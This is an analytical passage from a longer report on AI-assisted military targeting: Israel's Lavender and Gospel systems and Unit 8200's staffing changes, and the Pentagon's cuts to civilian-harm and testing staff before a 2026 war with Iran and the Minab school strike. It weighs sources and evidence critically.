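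*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes the Gospel and Lavender as decision-support systems and mentions that Israel has compared its software to a glorified Excel sheet. The IDF insists that a person approves every attack.

The training data for both systems reportedly had faults that analysts could have helped to correct. OPB reported that in 2021 the Israeli software had many examples of targets but none of the things analysts had examined and rejected, because the army hadn't kept them. The software needed those rejections to learn what not to mark as a target. Blaise Misztal, whose group wrote the report that identified this problem, hoped that the army had since fixed it. A source who worked with Lavender's data team told +972 that the team had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data, which made the system more likely to mark civilians.

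### How many people said what

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people and obtained documents, but its main claims about Unit 8200 rest on far fewer sources.

| Claim | Who told the Post |
|---|---|
| Engineers and technical staff made up 60% of the unit by October 2023, twice the share a decade earlier | One person |
| Commanders cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that didn't work on data mining | Three people |
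| Reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from a person or a machine | One former senior official, apparently supported by another |
| An internal audit found that some Arabic-language software misunderstood key slang | Two former senior military leaders |
| The focus on AI was a significant reason why the October attack surprised Israel | Two former senior commanders |

Some later accounts make the evidence look stronger. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'* presents the 60 per cent as a finding of the investigation, without mentioning that it came from one person. Misbar's *Investigation Uncovers Decade-Long Use of Israel's Secretive AI System in Gaza Attacks* (2025) keeps the attribution. The Jerusalem Post reports that the audit found the software couldn't tell whether "watermelon" meant the fruit or was Hamas's code word for a bomb. In the original investigation,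 the watermelon story comes from one person and is not connected to the audit.

Even if the 60 per cent figure is right, it doesn't show that anyone lost a post. If engineers' share of the unit rose from 30 to 60 per cent, everyone else's fell from 70 to 40. That would mean about 43 per cent fewer other posts if the unit stayed the same size, but no change in their number if it grew by three-quarters over the decade. The evidence for cuts is therefore the three people's statements, and the Post published no numbers from them.

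Unit 8200 also had good reasons to hire engineers. It collects much of its material by breaking into digital systems, and the volume of messages, emails and call records grew enormously over the decade. Engineers were needed to collect and find intercepts before analysts could translate them. This explains the hiring well, but not why commanders would remove colleagues for resisting AI.

The unit is unlikely to have shifted from linguists to engineers to save on wages. Most of its soldiers are conscripts, whom Israel pays very little, and an engineer costs no less than a linguist. The unit had a limited supply of both, because a gifted eighteen-year-old can train in Arabic or data science but seldom in both.

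The claim about unlabelled reports matters most for review. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but a commander who read the daily report couldn't tell which findings came from an algorithm. Even a commander who knew about the trouble with slang therefore couldn't give those findings extra scrutiny. The second official in the table wasn't sure that the people who compiled the reports could tell either. Labelling each finding would have taken almost no money or time, so neither explains why the labels were left out. The reason might be carelessness or a wish to protect the software from doubtful readers.

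### Twenty seconds or five hours

The most disputed point is how long people checked Lavender's nominations. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told +972 Magazine that, about two weeks into it, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked, and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. They said the army then allowed officers to adopt the software's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was whether the target was male, since Hamas's military wing has no women.

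The widely quoted figure of 20 seconds comes from one of the six, a senior officer called B., describing his own work. He said he did dozens of these checks a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A few weeks later, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* attributed the figure to "intelligence officers" in the plural.

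The Post reported much longer checks, from three minutes to five hours, for nominations from both systems. But two of its sources said the army loosened its rules at the start of the war, requiring one piece of human-derived evidence instead of two to confirm a Lavender prediction. One soldier said some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at times the target's sex was the only thing anyone confirmed. These accounts support +972's, though the same officers may have spoken to both outlets.

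The IDF denies most of this. In its first reply, printed in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. In a longer statement, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must independently examine every suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. It adds that inclusion in Lavender can't be the sole basis for identifying someone as a target.

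The Israeli scholars Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan describe a similar process, calling the software a "very preliminary" step before an assessment goes to a group of lawyers, engineers and more senior officers, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Sharma cites their account but still concludes that the army made its first wave of targeting decisions in great haste.

Much of the disagreement arises because the army describes its procedures and B. describes what officers did. The army's statements can be accurate even if hurried officers ignored those procedures. They specify who must look at a nomination but set no minimum time, so they are compatible with B.'s description of someone who held the post and signed the approval but had almost no time to look.

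The officers' and the army's accounts conflict on two other points. The officers said the army had authorised them to skip the independent examination, whereas the army says its regulations don't permit this. The army also denies using AI to predict who is a militant, which is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. The speaker, called "Colonel Yoav", described a system that rates people by their similarity to known militants, but didn't name it. He said his staff rank the results and set a threshold.

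Nobody outside the army can determine how common the short checks were. *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm*, by Human Rights Watch, states that it was not possible to document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

The time needed for longer checks can be roughly estimated. The Post reported that the target centre had about 300 soldiers working around the clock. Suppose a third of them were on duty at any time and did nothing but check Lavender's 37,000 names. They would finish in about two hours at 20 seconds per name, about 15 days at one hour, and 77 days at five hours. The real times would be longer because they also had other targets to check. But it seems the army could have spent an hour reviewing each person if commanders had accepted a slower campaign or fewer targets.

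One intelligence source told +972 that verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time, but that for a low-ranking target "you don't want to invest manpower and time". He was unusually direct about the incentive to save analysts' scarce hours, and he accepted that doing so would mean killing some people by mistake.

### Where commanders set the bar

Lavender produced ratings, and people decided what rating was high enough for an attack. B. said that on days when too few people met the usual threshold, his unit attacked at a lower one because superiors were shouting for more targets. The lower threshold added police officers and civil defence workers to the targets. The figure of 37,000 therefore depended as much on where the army set the threshold as on the software.

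Lowering the threshold also makes the 90 per cent figure out of date. Suppose that 10,000 people meet the original threshold and 10 per cent of them are not militants. Officers then lower it and add 5,000 people with weaker evidence against them, of whom 40 per cent are not militants. Now 3,000 of the 15,000 people on the list are not militants, an error rate of 20 per cent, which is twice what the earlier sample would lead officers to expect.

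The sample was large enough to be useful. If staff checked 300 names, the margin of error on 90 per cent would be only three or four points. But the staff tested whether Lavender had correctly linked a person to Hamas, and many mistakes came later. According to B., the most common mistake was that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the army then bombed that man at home with his family. Checking that the voice was male would not catch these errors. A linguist who had listened to the phone's owner for months might have noticed that somebody else was speaking.

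Commanders also decided how many civilians an attack could kill. Two of +972's sources said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 for each junior militant. B. said the limit rose and fell over time. The army says it assesses every strike individually. A soldier told the Post about software that counted mobile phones in a district to estimate how many people remained in about 50 buildings. A building estimated to be at most 25 per cent occupied could go to a commander for a decision. The count missed people whose phones were switched off and children without phones. The soldier thought that without the software, the army might have phoned residents to ask whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate.

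Many commentators think these choices mattered more than the technology. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 that the important thing is how the army used the systems, and "those are human decisions". A blogger with a very different view of the war reaches a similar conclusion in *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas*, on Outside the Beltway.

The end of the campaign against junior militants supports them. Another of +972's sources, E., said the mass bombing of these men lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, while others credited American pressure. Either way, the army still had the software, and commanders stopped using it for this purpose when their priorities changed. The dates are uncertain, because other sources said the army approved the lists two weeks into the war. If so, the bombing based on those lists can hardly have been over by then.

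Still, commanders could not have carried out this policy without something like Lavender. B. said that before the war the army didn't know who the junior militants were. An order to attack all of them would have had little effect if analysts had needed days to identify each one. The thresholds determined how many people the army marked and how many errors it accepted, and the software let it apply such low thresholds on a large scale.

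B. also preferred the machine because he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". He said everyone in the room, including him, had lost people on 7 October. More time for human review might not have helped much if the reviewers wanted revenge, as two other officers suggested some of their colleagues did. But using a model can't protect civilians from angry commanders if those commanders choose the threshold.

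RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Analysts with time to investigate doubtful nominations could have supplied the corrections, but once they checked only that a target was male, they had little to report.

### Back to Arabic

After the October attack, Israeli military intelligence began to rebuild its language skills. Ynet reports that, according to three people who spoke to the Post, Unit 8200 had recruited more Arabic-speaking analysts, some of them to evaluate and criticise the AI systems. By the summer of 2025 this had become official policy. The Japan Times reported that military intelligence was reviving a programme to recruit high-school students who study Arabic and would train all its troops in Arabic and Islam. The service also planned to depend less on technology and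 to develop analysts who understood Yemeni, Iraqi and Gazan dialects.

During the same war, Israel also built an Arabic-language AI model for a chatbot that analyses text messages and social media posts, according to Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*. Such a model can do more of a translator's routine work, but somebody who knows the slang has to find its mistakes. The new recruits may therefore spend less time listening to calls than their predecessors and more time checking software, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect.

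Israel keeps the unit's staffing secret, so outsiders can't easily tell how far the rebuilding had gone by late 2026. It was still at an early stage, though, because a pupil who joined the revived programme at 16 in 2025 won't reach conscription age until 2027 and will then need time to become a competent analyst. The IDF updated its statement on targeting software in October 2026. It still intends to use these tools and maintains that they don't replace analysts.

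The return to teaching soldiers Arabic looks like an admission that the earlier cuts were a mistake, but it also helped military intelligence's reputation. Military intelligence had taken most of the blame for 7 October, while the country was still arguing about what the prime minister had known. Arabic teaching was a visible remedy, and it embarrassed nobody still in command because Sariel had announced his resignation in September 2024.

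### Did the engineers win, or are the linguists blaming them?

On one reading, a technical faction took over Unit 8200 at the expense of language specialists. Sariel had predicted in print that most language analysts would become unnecessary. Once in command, he reportedly reorganised the unit around "AI factories", cut linguists and removed doubters. According to career theory, people will value the skills that got them promoted. Blaise Misztal, who visited in 2021, recalled that the senior commanders wanted to talk only about "the world's first AI war".

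This reading is plausible but incomplete, because a commander who sincerely believed that software would soon understand Arabic would have made the same cuts as one who wanted to promote his allies. Two of the Post's sources said one audit found that language software was less accurate than a human officer would have been. The Post doesn't date the audit, but its timing could help distinguish the two motives. If commanders knew the result and kept cutting linguists whose work the software had taken over, concern for accuracy can't explain the cuts. If the audit came after the cuts, or if commanders responded by rehiring linguists, Sariel may have been too optimistic. Proof would also require yearly staffing figures by specialty and a comparison of the leaders who left with their replacements.

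Alternatively, the displaced specialists may have their own reasons to blame the machines. The harshest quotations come from former commanders who ran the unit before the change or opposed it unsuccessfully. "The man was replaced by the machine," one of them said. After the disaster of 7 October, anyone who had worked in Israeli intelligence had a motive to blame someone else.

The critics' account of the attack also gives limited support to their case against AI. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel, so the unit still had someone able to understand them, but she couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The critics say the focus on technology had destroyed a "culture of warning" in which junior analysts could go straight to top commanders. That may be true, but senior officers ignored junior ones long before AI, and more linguists wouldn't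 have helped if commanders wouldn't meet with them.

Not all of the criticism was hindsight, however. The Post reports that the internal debate began years before the attack and that former commanders met during Sariel's tenure to discuss a "religious attitude toward AI". Memos or minutes from those years would show whether the critics warned about slang and unlabelled reports or mostly about their own standing. The officers who described the Lavender checks to +972 were not defending linguists' jobs, and B., who gave the most damaging account of human review, thought Lavender had been shown to work.

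On both readings, engineers gained and language specialists lost. The readings differ on whether the unit became worse at its work as a result. The best evidence would be a blind test in which analysts and software translated the same old intercepts, and examiners who knew what the speakers had been planning scored both. It would also help to know what the specialists thought of the Gospel's image recognition, which finds tunnels and does not threaten linguists' jobs. If they accepted it readily but fought the Arabic software, and that software matched them in the test, they were probably protecting their jobs.

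## The United States: cuts in review staff and the war with Iran

More is publicly known about the American cuts than about the Israeli ones, because signed memos, testimony to Congress and an inspector general's report record many of them. The Pentagon began removing reviewers in early 2025. A year later, US forces used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale in a war with Iran, and they bombed a school on the first day of the war.

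### Fewer reviewers and fewer testers

Civilian-harm specialists were the first staff to be cut. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command in President Trump's first term, told Fadel (2025) that the effort to protect civilians began in those years, when Islamic State fighters were hiding among civilians in Iraq and Syria. In 2022, a year after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon made this effort a formal programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. Its staff mapped where civilians were, suggested ways to attack that would endanger them less, and sometimes argued against a strike. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which opened in 2023, trained people for this work and collected data.

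| | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian-harm staff, whole department | Just under 200 | About 24, some part-time | Nearly 90% |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Civilian-harm team at Central Command | 10 or 16 | 1 | 90% or 94% |
| Office of operational testing | 94 | 45 | 52% |

The department-wide total comes from ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the number of staff left at fewer than 20. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) took the Center's figures from an annual report that the Pentagon had not released.

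Sources give two figures for the size of Central Command's civilian protection staff before the cuts. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, agreed when a senator asked whether he had gone from ten people to one, according to the Office of Senator Kelly's *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*. ProPublica puts the starting number at 16 and reports that the command had said it needed at least nine. Some of the 16 may have left before Cooper's count.

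Hegseth never announced a decision to end the programme. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), officials had orders to submit plans for closing the Center on the administration's first day. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the Army and the Pentagon's policy office proposed major changes in February 2025, and that the money then stopped without an announcement. Some commands apparently began cutting back because they expected the programme to be cut. One regional command had given up most of its specialists by March, and an official at another didn't want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

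The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that by the end of September 2025 the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan for the programme, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). The cuts don't explain all of these failures, since Just Security notes that many of the findings match earlier research on delays under the previous administration.

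The testing office checks whether new systems work in realistic conditions. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth signed an order that limited it to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support. It previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, a defence official told DefenseScoop. The office's public reports were one of the few ways for outsiders to learn whether an American weapon worked, but by August 2026 it had taken them all off its website, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*.

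### The commanders' objections

Early in 2025 Hegseth asked his top commanders to choose one of three options: cutting 65 per cent of the civilian-harm staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, or ending the programme. According to ProPublica, nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, and the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options. No option kept the whole programme, so the nine votes are poor evidence that those commanders wanted a cut of that size.

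Central Command warned in a memo that a reduction would increase the risk of "target misidentification". It also told Hegseth's staff that the programme had made its forces more lethal. The officers who wrote this needed to persuade a secretary who cared about lethality, so they may have exaggerated. But they were defending mostly civilian specialists outside their own career fields, and would not have gained promotions by doing so. They might have wanted protection from blame for a bad strike, but that would also have given them a reason to want fewer such strikes.

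The Army disagreed, and in February 2025 its acting secretary called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it. The Army ran the Center and paid for the programme's database, while commanders from every service used the results. Ending the programme would therefore save the Army more money, and harm its work less, than it would for a command about to carry out strikes. This matches Halperin's account of how services treat marginal missions, though the Army may also have sincerely believed that other staff were doing the same work.

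The commanders' replies fit Halperin's theory less well. The combat commands tried to keep these specialists, and a civilian secretary overruled the commands.

### The strategy and the memorandum

While these offices shrank, the Pentagon created new ways to adopt AI quickly. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, also officially called the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written in statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting, hiring and data sharing. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

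He also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Under the strategy, future funding for AI systems depends mainly on how much people use them and on their "mission impact". The public text includes no measure of errors or civilian harm. One of the strategy's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means carrying out attacks.

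In a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump ordered the update of Directive 3000.09 and told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum is more cautious than the strategy. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and gives the defence secretary and the intelligence chief 120 days, until early October, to submit standard testing methods.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, think many of the old barriers should have been removed long ago. They object that the memorandum assigned no office and no money to making sure that AI systems are safe and reliable. They also attribute the 30-day deadline to the memorandum, but it comes from the January strategy. Their main point still holds, because testers can't examine a new model properly in a month if half the testing staff has gone. Removing barriers also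 did not make everything faster, since the department missed its own July deadline for the strategy's first demonstrations.

### What the department wanted to keep open

Hegseth's strategy gave the Pentagon's buyers 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which soon brought it into conflict with the Pentagon. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes the dispute as being over who had the final say on restrictions.

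Anthropic's terms also required a person to make any decision about a military target. A source familiar with the work told CBS News that people were already doing so. If so, the terms would have changed little about targeting in early 2026. The department was protecting its freedom to act differently later.

The Pentagon may have objected less to the limits themselves than to a supplier's power to enforce them. OpenAI announced that its own agreement with the Pentagon respected three "red lines", including one on autonomous lethal weapons. By May the Pentagon had also increased the number of AI suppliers for its most secret networks from one to eight, so no single company's terms could constrain it as much. The June memorandum then required contracts to prevent any company from blocking, disabling or altering a system that American forces rely on. Agencies must, as far as the law allows,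 end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Commanders have good reason to want this, because a supplier that can withdraw its software during a war can affect the outcome. None of these measures shows that the Pentagon plans to remove people from targeting.

### A thousand targets in a day

The war began on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon counted 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, so the first day was roughly three times as busy. Cooper told Congress in May that his forces had used 13,629 munitions. Some reports treat that figure as the number of strikes, but forces can drop several bombs on one target.

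Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. The source who spoke to CBS News said Claude had a smaller role, mainly summarising intelligence reports and finding patterns in them. The Pentagon hasn't said exactly what the software did. People involved in its internal inquiry told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that with Maven it took several minutes.

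The Pentagon's assurance about humans in the loop was general. The best-known statement about the Iran campaign itself comes from Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a think tank, who told CBS News that "a human is still in the loop". He also said the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. That rate would mean more than 19,000 strikes in 38 days, so he was probably describing the busiest days. Neither he nor the unnamed source said how many people checked each target or how long they took.

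If planners had had a week to check the first day's 1,000 targets and had worked 12 hours a day, Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist would have had five minutes for each target, while ten specialists would have had 50 minutes. Many targets, such as a radar in the desert, need less time than that, though a building in a town may need much more.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. Early reports, including one in The Daily Beast, put the number of dead at about 168. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

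Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg. The government has never publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump at first blamed Iran. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. Officials involved in it have anonymously described only some of its findings, so the published report could add to or contradict their account.

By their account, the error began with old data. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound, and the main American intelligence database still classed the site as military. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database.

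The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds, citing a New York Times report, that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have included the walls and the pitch, so either the image was older than reported or the school was visible and nobody recognised it. Newer images would have helped if the image was too old, but if the school was visible, somebody needed to look more carefully.

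The site was entered into Maven under its old label, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

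Palantir and the investigators could both be right. If Maven wasn't designed to check the age of its data, it could have worked as intended while its users wrongly took the lack of a warning as reassurance. This would be an error of omission, which the West Point experiment couldn't measure. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some. Such a check might have been possible before the war. CBS News could not establish whether Claude played any part in the Minab strike.

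Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault also left less time to finalise targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That is a good reason to attack many sites at once but a weaker reason to check them in a hurry, because a building that has stood for years can be listed and reviewed long before a war starts. They may not have been able to do this if the decision to fight came late.

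### Would a reviewer have caught it?

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials in the inquiry attributed this to the staff cuts and to a decision not to involve the specialists in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. Restoring the posts would not have been enough to identify the school unless planners also consulted the specialists.

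If someone had consulted the specialists, they would have had a fair chance of noticing the school. It operated openly, and mapping civilian life around a target was part of their job. But the wrong label had survived the years when the programme was fully staffed. Specialists usually examine a place when somebody proposes to attack it, so they may never have had a reason to look at Minab. The bad data predated the cuts, but the cuts removed one of the last opportunities to find it. The officials were unsure whether a review would have been enough.

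The public doesn't know who approved the target, how long they looked at it, which image they saw, or whether they could have found the analyst's note from 2019. It also doesn't know whether Maven recommended the site because of anything except its label. These facts would help to apportion the blame.

UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. They found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that its failure "went beyond negligence". Their report isn't binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes. It deals more with the government's legal duty than with the part each official or program played.

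The Pentagon's own report has been nearly complete for months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff that it would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still under way. The elections have passed, and the report does not appear to be public. In July, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

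A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could still delay, because it decides when an investigation is complete. Holding a report back until after an election looks like blame avoidance, though here it protects the administration at least as much as the military.

### The Pentagon's case and its critics

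Cooper has given the fullest defence of the cuts at Central Command. He told the Senate that protecting civilians had gone from compliance to "part of the culture", and that dozens or even hundreds of people were involved. He said the nine specialists had moved to other roles but still worked on civilian protection. This arrangement is reasonable if those people have the time and training, but someone with another job has less time to question a target. Cooper gave no figures on how many attacks they changed or stopped.

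Cooper also said that Minab was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, had recorded more than 300 in Iran. When a senator asked about reports of strikes on 22 schools and several hospitals, he replied that there was no way to corroborate them. The Army had stopped funding the database that could have helped to corroborate such reports, and a command with poor records of civilian harm will know of few cases regardless of its culture.

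Some of the case for software comes from the Center itself, whose annual report described using Maven to develop a tool that shows commanders more of the civilian environment. A current defence official told The Intercept that this gave civilians a "better layer of protection", apparently referring to this tool and not to Maven's targeting functions. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* applies the quotation to Maven as a whole and claims that Hegseth replaced the dismissed staff with AI. The Intercept's account shows only that the cuts and the new tools overlapped in time.

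The Center also built a prototype AI assistant that reportedly cut the time for producing a civilian assessment by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. If the labour required fell by the same proportion, nine people could produce as many assessments as 300 working the old way, far more than the 40 who used to work there. That would be a strong argument for a smaller staff if the assessments were as accurate as before and commanders read them, but no figure for their accuracy is public. Current and former officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff couldn't investigate Minab or other major incidents.

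Critics of the cuts include most of the people who did the work and some senators. In April, 11 senators wrote that civilian deaths in Iran reflected a "broader disregard" for limiting harm (Office of Senator Luján, 2026). They cited reports that Hegseth had overruled senior officers and cut the commands' civilian-harm staff by more than 90 per cent. Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democrats wrote in July that the cuts lead to misidentified targets, wasted munitions and failed strikes.

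Much of the July letter repeats the inspector general's report, which relays what officials at the Joint Staff and the commands told him, so the letter adds little independent evidence. The officials were well placed to know, but they were predicting higher risks, and nobody has published error rates from before and after the cuts. Wes Bryant, the Center's former chief of harm assessments, called the inspector general's report a "whitewash". Just Security also reports doubts about the office's political independence. If the office did lean towards the administration, its criticisms are more credible.

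### Cost, speed and "lethality"

Hegseth said he was cutting the testing office because its extra functions slowed the delivery of new systems and because the cut would save more than $300 million a year (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). The order removed 52 civilian posts. Even at $250,000 a year each, those posts would account for only $13 million, so almost all of the saving would have to come from contractors and other spending that the memo doesn't itemise.

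Cost explains the civilian-harm cuts less well. The whole programme cost about $80 million a year and the Center $7 million, according to ProPublica. The larger figure is about 3.5 per cent of what the Pentagon has requested for Maven and a related system in fiscal year 2027. In memos described by reporters, the Army's stated objection was redundancy. The Army saved a little of its own money, which may have influenced it, but the programme was too small to be where a department seeking large savings would start.

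Speed is the best-documented motive for the January strategy and the June memorandum, and one of two documented motives for the testing cuts. The military argument for speed is sound, because an army can lose a war while it waits for systems to be certified. But faster targeting is not given in any of the published documents as the reason for dismissing civilian-harm specialists. The argument also applies less to the target at Minab, which was a fixed building.

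The remaining possible motive is a belief that review hampers fighting. Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the focus on civilians "woke" and out of step with "maximum lethality". This account is second-hand, but his public statements are consistent with it. He promised an audience of generals and admirals an end to "overbearing rules of engagement". According to Air University, he said of the obstacles to AI, including testing, that "we are blowing up these barriers". Officials who spoke to ProPublica in March described his approach as more aggression and less accountability. The evidence supports this motive for the civilian-harm cuts better than it supports cost or speed. The motive is more a belief about how to fight than an institutional incentive, though it may well have suited an Army that didn't want to pay for the Center.

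In each case, the law appears to have limited how far the Pentagon could go. Hegseth reduced the testing office to its "core statutory function", and his Barrier Removal Board can waive only rules that Congress didn't write. Closing the Center also requires an act of Congress, and in May 2025 the Pentagon asked for a repeal, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. Congress did not grant it, and nine people remained. Bryant says the Pentagon keeps them so that it can claim to obey the law. He lost his job in the cuts and is not a neutral source, but a current defence official agreed with him. If they are right, the Pentagon is keeping these posts to protect itself after taking away most of their influence.

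In April 2026, less than two months after Minab, the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed a partial revival with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of the old total. The Center would move from the Army to the Joint Staff, and the regional commands could rebuild their teams. The commanders whom Hegseth had polled endorsed the plan, ProPublica reports. Colby wrote that 70 staff could handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to those harmed. These tasks all come after an attack. They would help the Pentagon answer its critics, but they would not add a reviewer to check targets before a strike unless commanders also brought the new teams into planning.
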